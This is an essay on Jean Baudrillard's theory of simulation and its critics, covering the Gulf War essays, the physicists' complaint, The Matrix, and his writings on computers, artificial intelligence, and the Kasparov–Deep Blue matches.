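The extreme form of the theory is that nobody can any longer tell the real from the simulated. Baudrillard argued for this with a distinction from Littré's French dictionary. A person who pretends to be ill can just stay in bed, but a person who simulates an illness produces some of its symptoms. He said that a doctor who sees real symptoms cannot treat the patient as either ill or well. But this shows only that one test has failed. A neurologist who doubts that a patient's seizures are epileptic can record the brain's electrical activity during one.

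He made the same argument about terrorism. A bombing in Italy might be the work of the far left, the far right, the centre or the police, and he held that all these accounts were true at once. He thought that looking for proof would not stop the "vertigo of interpretation". Italian courts did later distinguish the crime from the staging, though it took them many years. They convicted neo-fascists of the 1980 bombing of Bologna railway station and secret-service officers of laying false trails. Investigation also clarified the Tasaday case. Journalists who reached the group in 1986 reported that its members had been posing as cave-dwellers. Specialists still dispute how much was staged, but few accept the claim of eight centuries of isolation.

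Baudrillard's answer to such cases was that trials and exposures restore people's faith in a reality that no longer exists. He could reconcile any evidence with his extreme claim in this way, so the claim cannot be refuted and gives us very little information.

One of Baudrillard's thought experiments counts against his theory. He imagined someone staging a bank robbery with harmless weapons and a trustworthy hostage, and said it would go wrong because a policeman would really shoot or a customer would have a heart attack. He concluded that the established order turns everything into the real, but a simpler conclusion is that a bullet does the same damage however people interpret the robbery.

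### America, and the end of the Nanterre post

Baudrillard began to travel widely in 1980 and spent a long time in the United States. He started a diary around then, which he drew on for *America* (1986), a book about motorways, fast food, suburbs and deserts. In 1981 he called Disneyland's car park "a veritable concentration camp". But he later found the country more alive than France and called it "the primitive society of the future", according to Encyclopedia.com's *Baudrillard, Jean 1929-*. The book made him a celebrity in American art circles, and his talk at New York's Whitney Museum in 1987 drew a large crowd of admirers.

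The order in which the translations appeared shaped this reputation. A short English volume of his writing on simulation came out in 1983, but *The System of Objects* and *The Consumer Society* did not appear in English until 1996 and 1998. Many English-speaking readers therefore read his theory about Disneyland without knowing his earlier sociological work on washing machines and credit. They usually called him a postmodernist. He disliked the word and told Gane, "It's not even a concept," although he used it himself in some of his 1990s books.

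His university career was ending in the same years. Baudrillard told Gane that the complicity he had once felt with his students had gone, that the university had become "a foreign and tiresome environment", and that he should have left sooner. In 1987 he published his habilitation, the qualification for a full professorship, as *L'Autre par lui-même*, translated as *The Ecstasy of Communication*. Kellner and the Encyclopedia.com entry both say that he left Nanterre that year. The entry also says that he had risen to professor there, but Baudrillard himself told Gane that he was "never a professor".

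He next became scientific director of IRIS, a socio-economic research institute at the University of Paris-Dauphine, but sources differ on when. Encyclopedia.com gives only the year 1990, while other biographical notices have him there from 1986 to 1990. These dates are compatible if he started at Dauphine shortly before he left Nanterre and his term ended in 1990. The most certain of the three dates is 1987, when he left Nanterre.

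Baudrillard remained famous after he lost his place in the university. In 1989 the weekly *L'Événement du jeudi* polled about 700 journalists, writers, university teachers and artists, and asked each to rank five people who represented intellectual power in France. Gane reports that Baudrillard came eighth, level with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the historian Georges Duby. Pierre Bourdieu, who had reportedly examined his thesis and now held a chair at the Collège de France, ranked lower. The poll measured renown among people who write and broadcast, and Kellner says Baudrillard had a smaller following among sociologists.

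### The Gulf War essays

On 4 January 1991, eleven days before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait, the newspaper *Libération* printed Baudrillard's article "The Gulf War Will Not Take Place". Within two weeks American and British aircraft were bombing Baghdad. Baudrillard wrote a second essay during the fighting, asking whether the war was really taking place, and a third after it ended, saying that it had not taken place. All three appeared that May as *The Gulf War Did Not Take Place* (1991).

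Baudrillard based his forecast on the Cold War, in which each side had armed itself so that neither would have to fight. He thought the Western powers had become so used to deterrence that they deterred themselves, and could threaten and broadcast a war but not fight one. Gane points out that few other theories had produced such a definite prediction, and that when the bombing began, Baudrillard could have admitted that something was wrong with his theory. Baudrillard argued instead that the invasion was not a war.

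In *Uncritical Theory* (1992), the British philosopher Christopher Norris attacked the essays. He objected that widespread disinformation does not make questions of truth obsolete, and that critics needed to establish what had happened because governments had lied. The Spectator's *Revelling in illusion* (2025), a hostile review of Fantin and Nicol's biography, repeats the objection and adds that Baudrillard thought the war was "a put-up job", like the faked Mars landing in the film *Capricorn One*.

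Paul Patton, who translated the essays, shows in his introduction that this is a misreading. Baudrillard knew that the bombs were real. By "war" he meant a conflict like those of the 1940s, in which two sides fight each other and either might win. Patton accepts that the attack killed a huge number of Iraqis, citing official estimates of about 100,000, though many later estimates are much lower. But the two armies barely met, and viewers at home saw footage from cameras in the noses of guided bombs and very few bodies. CNN once went live to reporters in the Gulf, who said they were watching CNN to find out what was going on. Patton compares such a "virtual" war to a crash on computerised financial markets, which happens electronically but still ruins people.

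Patton also recalls the witness who told American politicians that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators in Kuwait and left them to die. She was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, and a public relations firm had coached her. Patton warns that anyone who merely denounces such lies keeps up the illusion that television is normally truthful. But the story supports Norris's position more than Baudrillard's, since people know it was propaganda only because somebody checked who she was.

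Patton's defence works for the last essay, whose title is a provocative way of saying that the fighting was one-sided, but not for the first, which readers naturally took as a forecast. Patton concedes that Baudrillard sometimes bent the facts, as when he wrote that the war had no accidents, and that his picture of Saddam Hussein as a rug salesman was an orientalist cliché.

### The physicists' complaint

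In October 1997, the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont published the French edition of *Fashionable Nonsense*, in which they accused several famous French thinkers of using scientific terms out of context or without regard for their meaning. Their chapter on Baudrillard brought a new audience to a sentence from his Gulf War book, in which he wrote that the space of war had become "non-Euclidean" and a "hyperspace with multiple refractivity". They ask what a Euclidean space of war would look like, and note that no such hyperspace exists in mathematics or physics. They also quote a passage in which he reversed an idea from chaos theory, imagining hurricanes that end in the beating of a butterfly's wings.

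The obvious defence is that these are metaphors, and Sokal and Bricmont grant that some of them are. But this defence covers only part of a passage that the philosopher Thomas Nagel quotes in his review, *The Sleep of Reason*. Baudrillard wrote that the shortest path in Euclidean space is a straight line, and that the Enlightenment pictured history as a straight line towards progress and democracy. At the end of the twentieth century, he wrote, a curvature was deflecting every path. The curvature makes sense as a metaphor, since movements that aim at progress do sometimes end up somewhere else. But he then added the "sphericity of time" and a distorted gravitational field, which contribute only a scientific tone.

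Nagel notes that the authors limited their criticism and did not claim to have refuted Baudrillard's theory. His examples of Disneyland and the replica at Lascaux do not depend on geometry. The charge would have been more damaging against the 1976 chapter on codes, where Baudrillard used genetics both as imagery and as evidence.

### *The Matrix*

The science-fiction film *The Matrix* (1999) brought the theory its largest audience. In the film, machines keep people unconscious and feed them a computer-generated world. The hero wakes up and joins the rebels outside. In an early scene, he hides things in a hollowed-out copy of *Simulacra and Simulation*. In a 2002 *New York Times* article, *French Philosopher Talks Back to 'The Matrix'*, Brent Staples wrote that the film had turned a dense book for graduate students into a cult hit, and that Baudrillard seemed to suppress a yawn when asked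 about it.

Baudrillard explained his objection in June 2003, when the journalist Aude Lancelin interviewed him for the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur*. The *International Journal of Baudrillard Studies* published an English translation in July 2004. He said that the filmmakers' staff had approached him about the sequels and that he had not considered taking part. He complained that the film confuses simulation with Plato's older problem of illusion. Plato's prisoners take shadows on a cave wall for real things, but a prisoner who escapes can see the daylight. The film's characters are likewise either inside the false world or outside it, but in Baudrillard's theory nobody can get outside the simulation. The film's use of his phrase "the desert of the real" shows the difference. A rebel leader uses it for the ruined planet that the hero finds on waking, whereas Baudrillard meant the scraps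 of reality left in the world we already live in.

Baudrillard was right about the first film but less fair to its sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), in which the hero learns that the machines had planned for the rebellion as part of their system. He had made a very similar point about protest and consumer society in 1970. He mentioned the scene to Lancelin but said he disagreed with it too, because he did not believe any system could close itself so completely.

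He also told her that American artists who called themselves Simulationists had made a similar mistake in the 1980s by treating a hypothesis as "an irrefutable fact". Their mistake was partly understandable, because in 1981 he had written without qualification that Los Angeles was no longer real.

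## Computers, the virtual and artificial intelligence, 1983 to 2007

In 1983 Baudrillard published "The Ecstasy of Communication", an essay that applied his theory of simulation to the home. He argued that people had once treated the home as a scene, or stage, on which they acted out family life, and their possessions as a mirror in which they saw who they were. A screen and a network had now replaced the scene and the mirror. In his account, someone at a terminal receives messages, deals with them and passes them on, rather than looking for a reflection of themselves.

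One of his examples was a Japanese car that talks, reports on its own condition and the driver's, and might refuse to run if the driver is unfit. In his account, such a car matters for the information it exchanges with the driver, and hardly at all for impressing the neighbours. He later reworked the essay as the first chapter of his habilitation, *The Ecstasy of Communication*. It opens with the claim that "there is no longer a system of objects", rejecting the phrase he had used as the title of his thesis.

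Baudrillard's line about the screen and the network appears in his essay in *The Anti-Aesthetic*, a 1983 collection, which is where Yeghiayan's bibliography of his work lists the essay. But his biographers Fantin and Nicol date the line to 1986 in The Week's *Jean Baudrillard philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT*.

The earlier date places the essay at the start of home computing in France, when the telephone service was beginning to lend subscribers the Minitel, a small terminal for looking up numbers, booking trains and writing to strangers. In *Interview with Jean Baudrillard*, Maniquis asked him about a trial of 5,000 of these terminals in Strasbourg. Someone had hacked the system, and residents had begun arranging meetings and sending each other obscene messages. Baudrillard had not seen the television documentary about it. He used "obscene" in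 a wider sense, with a pun on "scene", for anything so fully exposed that nothing was left to imagine, which could include a household's bills.

### Watching machines think

Baudrillard's main essay on artificial intelligence, "Xerox and Infinity", first appeared in September 1987. Yeghiayan traces it to an issue of the journal *Traverses* on "virtual machines". Baudrillard was a longtime member of the journal's editorial board, according to Tee (1989). The essay appeared in English as a London pamphlet, *Xerox and Infinity* (1988), whose first edition was a photocopy. He then included it in *The Transparency of Evil* (1990).

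In the essay, Baudrillard asks why people want intelligent machines at all. He made much the same argument in *Video World and Fractal Subject* (1988), a text for the Austrian festival Ars Electronica. He thought people may secretly doubt their own intelligence, or have so much useless intelligence that they unload it onto machines, which they can then play with and laugh at. He compared this with politics, where citizens leave power to politicians and can then laugh at the wish to rule.

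In return, the machine provides what Baudrillard called the "spectacle of thought". He believed that people would rather watch thinking than do it. He had described this habit in *America*, writing that people at word processors were contemplating "the operation of their own brains".

This explanation leaves out the most common motive, which is to get work done. An accountant buys a spreadsheet program to finish the accounts on time. Baudrillard also allowed for both too little intelligence and too much, so it is hard to imagine a user his explanation would not fit. His remark about watching is better because it applies to some users and not others. A student who hands in an essay written by a program has only watched, while one who questions the draft has had to think.

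He also gave up the idea of alienation, which Lefebvre had taught him to look for in the home. Baudrillard argued that a factory worker faces the machine as something foreign and so remains human, though alienated. He likened a computer or a video camera to a contact lens or a pacemaker. The user and the device form one circuit, and nobody can say which part of the result is human. He concluded that the question "Am I a Man or am I a machine?" no longer has an answer.

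Yet Baudrillard firmly distinguished AI from people. According to The Week, he saw AI as a prosthesis for the mind, comparable to an artificial limb, and thought it could never take pleasure in its own operations as people do in love, music or sport. This distinction is compatible with the uncertainty if the uncertainty concerns a person joined to a computer and the distinction concerns a computer by itself.

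### A world turned into data

In *The Perfect Crime* (1995; English translation 1996), Baudrillard moved from the computer user to the world as a whole. The crime is the murder of reality, which would consist in "the transformation of all our acts and all events into pure information". It would be perfect in the sense of complete, with nothing left unrecorded or unrealised. He illustrated this with Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God", in which Tibetan monks believe that the world will have served its purpose once they have written down every name of God, which would take them centuries. They hire computer technicians (from IBM, in Baudrillard's telling). The computer finishes the list in a few months, and the stars go out one by one as the technicians walk down the mountain.

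He called this condition the virtual and thought it worse than Debord's spectacle, whose spectators could still criticise what they watched. In the virtual, people are performers themselves and already have all the information, so a critic has nothing to unmask. He added that denouncing virtual technology implies that an original, untouched life exists somewhere else. Much of his own book sits awkwardly with this argument, because it reads like a denunciation.

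Baudrillard explained this through "high definition", the rule that the more perfectly a medium reproduces something, the less remains of the thing. He gave the example of a Peking Opera scene in which two actors on a lit stage act out a duel in the dark. Their weapons pass close to each other's bodies without touching, and the audience feels the darkness. A film crew would turn off the lights and use infra-red cameras, which would destroy the illusion. Baudrillard regarded AI as the high definition of thought because it carries out analysis and calculation in full but leaves out the play with illusion that he considered essential to thinking. He complained that there was "not a shadow of artifice in it".

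He also applied his old theory of the gift to computers. Under this theory, nobody may return a gift at once. A guest who immediately repays a dinner with one of equal value treats it as a debt and insults the host. For Baudrillard, communication in "real time" constantly breaks this rule because every message gets an instant reply. But people who talk face to face also answer each other within a second. He allowed that the necessary delay might be minute, and a computer can easily wait that long before replying.

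Baudrillard's most concrete forecast was that people would adapt their thinking to the machine until they thought "only what the machine can take in and process". People did later learn to cut their questions down to keywords for search engines. Chatbots, which accept ordinary sentences, have since partly reversed this habit.

Debrix argues in *AI's Perfect Crime* that people wanted this crime and turned to AI to complete it, and that those now alarmed about losing control are therefore mourning a human subject who was already disappearing. Baudrillard, however, insisted that the crime is never perfect, because the world always leaves traces that no record captures.

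### Kasparov against Deep Blue

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match by four points to two. Deep Blue searched roughly 100 million positions a second and chose the move that led to the best score. Baudrillard wrote about the match in *Libération* on 1 April, in an article that Yeghiayan lists as "Deep Blue ou la mélancolie de l'ordinateur" ("Deep Blue, or the computer's melancholia").

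Baudrillard argued that when Kasparov played Deep Blue, only Kasparov had an opponent. In extracts translated in *Radical Illusion (A Game Against)* (Galloway, 2007), he wrote that for the computer there is "nothing across the table". A person facing an opponent can bluff, set a lure or play below full strength, but the machine must always play at its maximum. Kasparov had said that he played without thinking, and Baudrillard saw this as a power to let go of one's own thought. Deep Blue could only proceed "within the confines of its own programme", a phrase that recalls his 1968 argument that automating a machine fixes its function. He advised human players to be "technically incorrect".

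*How to Lose to a Chess Playing Computer According to Jean Baudrillard* (Genosko, 2017) connects this praise of weakness with *For a Critique of the Political Economy of the Sign* (1972). In that book, Baudrillard admired the young offender in the film *The Loneliness of the Long-Distance Runner*, who throws a race to deny his institution the glory. He also wrote that maintaining the rules of a game matters more than winning. A runner who won every race would break the exchange of victory and defeat, and the community would eventually have to suppress him.

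This helps to explain an odd forecast in the 1996 article. Baudrillard wrote that the machine "will always get beaten in the end", if not by an opponent then by play itself. The prediction about opponents soon failed. In May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue beat Kasparov by three and a half points to two and a half, and today no human champion can beat a good chess program. The prediction about play itself is too vague to test. The remark from 1972 has held up well, since chess tournaments forbid players to consult computers, which is one way for a community to deal with a competitor who always wins.

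Baudrillard was wrong that a machine must play at full strength. Programmers can set a chess program to play badly, and some programs have had a "contempt" setting, which makes them avoid a draw against a weaker opponent even when a draw is the best result available. Baudrillard could answer that in these cases the programmer has chosen to be weak, but that would make the programmers part of the player, and Deep Blue's programmers knew they were facing Kasparov. Genosko reports that one of them, Murray Campbell, saw that Kasparov was adopting a special, more restricted style against computers, which IBM's team could exploit.

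Baudrillard returned to the matches in *Impossible Exchange* (1999) and conceded a good deal. According to Genosko, Baudrillard thought Kasparov and the computer had exchanged roles in 1997. Kasparov had tried to calculate like a computer, and the computer had managed to "play against its own calculating nature". It had passed over an obvious move for one that brought no immediate advantage, and Kasparov could not understand how. He suspected that human experts were secretly guiding it, as a hidden player had operated the famous eighteenth-century chess automaton.

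Baudrillard conceded too much in one respect, because the machine was still calculating, though better than before. IBM's team had worked with grandmasters to improve how the program scored a position, so that a quiet move could now outscore one that won material.

Baudrillard refused to conclude from Kasparov's defeat that the machine had begun to think like a human, since "the inhuman can mimic the human to perfection" and still be inhuman. He distinguished intelligence from thought. He used "intelligence" to mean calculation and problem-solving, at which one can win or lose and which people can hand over to machines. Thought, in his view, has no set use and is not a contest. He urged people to stop competing with machines over intelligence and to rely on thought instead. He even called Kasparov's defeat good fortune, because it showed that computers could relieve people of calculation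 and leave thought free for things that serve no purpose.

This reversed his 1987 view that handing intelligence to machines let people put off thinking indefinitely. He now thought it gave them room to think. But he never quite chose between the two views, since Debrix quotes another page of *Impossible Exchange* where he calls artificial intelligence "the final solution to thinking".

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. He had recently beaten Topalov 4–0, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics and made human creativity more important. The match fits badly with Baudrillard's division, because both players were calculating, inventing and trying to win at the same time.

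### Integral reality and the last years

In *The Intelligence of Evil or the Lucidity Pact* (2004), Baudrillard calls the completed virtual world "integral reality", a term that had already appeared at the front of *The Perfect Crime*. Chris Turner, who translated both books, explains in his introduction to the English edition (2005) that integral reality goes further than simulation by turning the whole world into something known and rationally ordered. Carnegie (2008) illustrates the idea with the Borges fable about a map, which Baudrillard had used in 1981. In Carnegie's account, the map now covers everything people once lived directly and forces all of it to be visible.

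Baudrillard used "evil" in the title for whatever cannot be reconciled with such a system or absorbed into it, which has little to do with wickedness. *Artificial Intelligence in Jean Baudrillard's The Intelligence of Evil*, an Italian journal article, treats AI as a tool for removing whatever is too opaque to control, and finds in the book both a human wish to resist and a system defeated by its own mechanisms. On this reading, integral reality is an ambition that never quite succeeds. This position is easier to defend than his claims of 1981 and is consistent with his objection to the second *Matrix* film.

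Baudrillard's last teaching post was as professor of media philosophy at the European Graduate School in Saas-Fee, Switzerland. The school, which dates from 1994, says on its page that he taught there "from its earliest period" until he died, but gives no starting year. According to Turner, the economist Marc Guillaume apparently offered him his previous post, at Dauphine. Baudrillard and Guillaume later wrote a book together.

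Baudrillard wrote about computers but mostly avoided using them. In March 1996 he told the interviewer Claude Thibaut that he had got no further than the fax and the answering machine. He preferred a typewriter because the page stayed at a distance where he could see it and work on it. In *Cool Memories II* he called himself "a primate in the world of artificial intelligence" and said that he looked for the film on a computer screen and found only the subtitles. His distance from computers helped him observe people in front of screens, but he had much less to say about how the programs worked.

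Baudrillard died in Paris on 6 March 2007, aged seventy-seven. According to Gane (2017), Baudrillard had been developing a larger framework since 1996, built on the global, the universal and the singular, and had explored only part of it in *The Intelligence of Evil*.

### The claim that he predicted AI

When Baudrillard wrote about artificial intelligence, he was interpreting a field that already existed. Researchers had been working on it under that name since 1956, and when "Xerox and Infinity" appeared, companies were already selling programs that imitated the decisions of experts. In The Week, Fantin and Nicol present him as the philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT, which is wrong if taken literally. He did not forecast a date or a method, and nothing in his account of calculation anticipates programs that learn from vast quantities of text.

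Baudrillard imagined each person alone at the controls of a machine, like an astronaut in a bubble. The biographers also credit him with foreseeing the smartphone because of this image, though it fits a Minitel user at least as well.

Their argument about behaviour is stronger. They point out that people now ask chatbots to make decisions for them, as if consulting an oracle, and that Baudrillard thought the danger lay more in people's wish to hand things over to machines than in the technology. This was perceptive for 1987, but the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had given a similar warning in 1976, after seeing people confide in ELIZA, a simple conversation program he had written in the 1960s.

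Baudrillard's phrase about a machine "within the confines of its own programme" has become unconvincing. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Nobody had put that result into the model, because nobody knew it. One can still say that the model stayed within its programme, because every computation does, but in that sense the phrase sets no limit on what a machine can find out.

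A defender of Baudrillard can reply that his distinction was never about ability. By 1999 he had accepted that a machine might imitate people perfectly, and he had defined thought so that no victory or proof could count as thinking. This reply is fair for *Impossible Exchange*, but not for the 1996 article, in which he predicted that the machine would lose. It also leaves the distinction as hard to test against evidence as his extreme claim about simulation, because no achievement could ever show that a machine thinks.

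Baudrillard's distinction between thought and intelligence is hard to apply to pure mathematics. A machine found the answer to Erdős's question. The question had no practical purpose, which by Baudrillard's test places it with thought, but it also had a right answer, which places it with intelligence.

His earlier test, pleasure, avoids this difficulty, because solving a problem is different from enjoying it. Fantin and Nicol suggest that Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, might contradict him, since a Facebook post in her name claimed "very real emotions". The post was publicity and gives no reason to think the program behind her feels anything.
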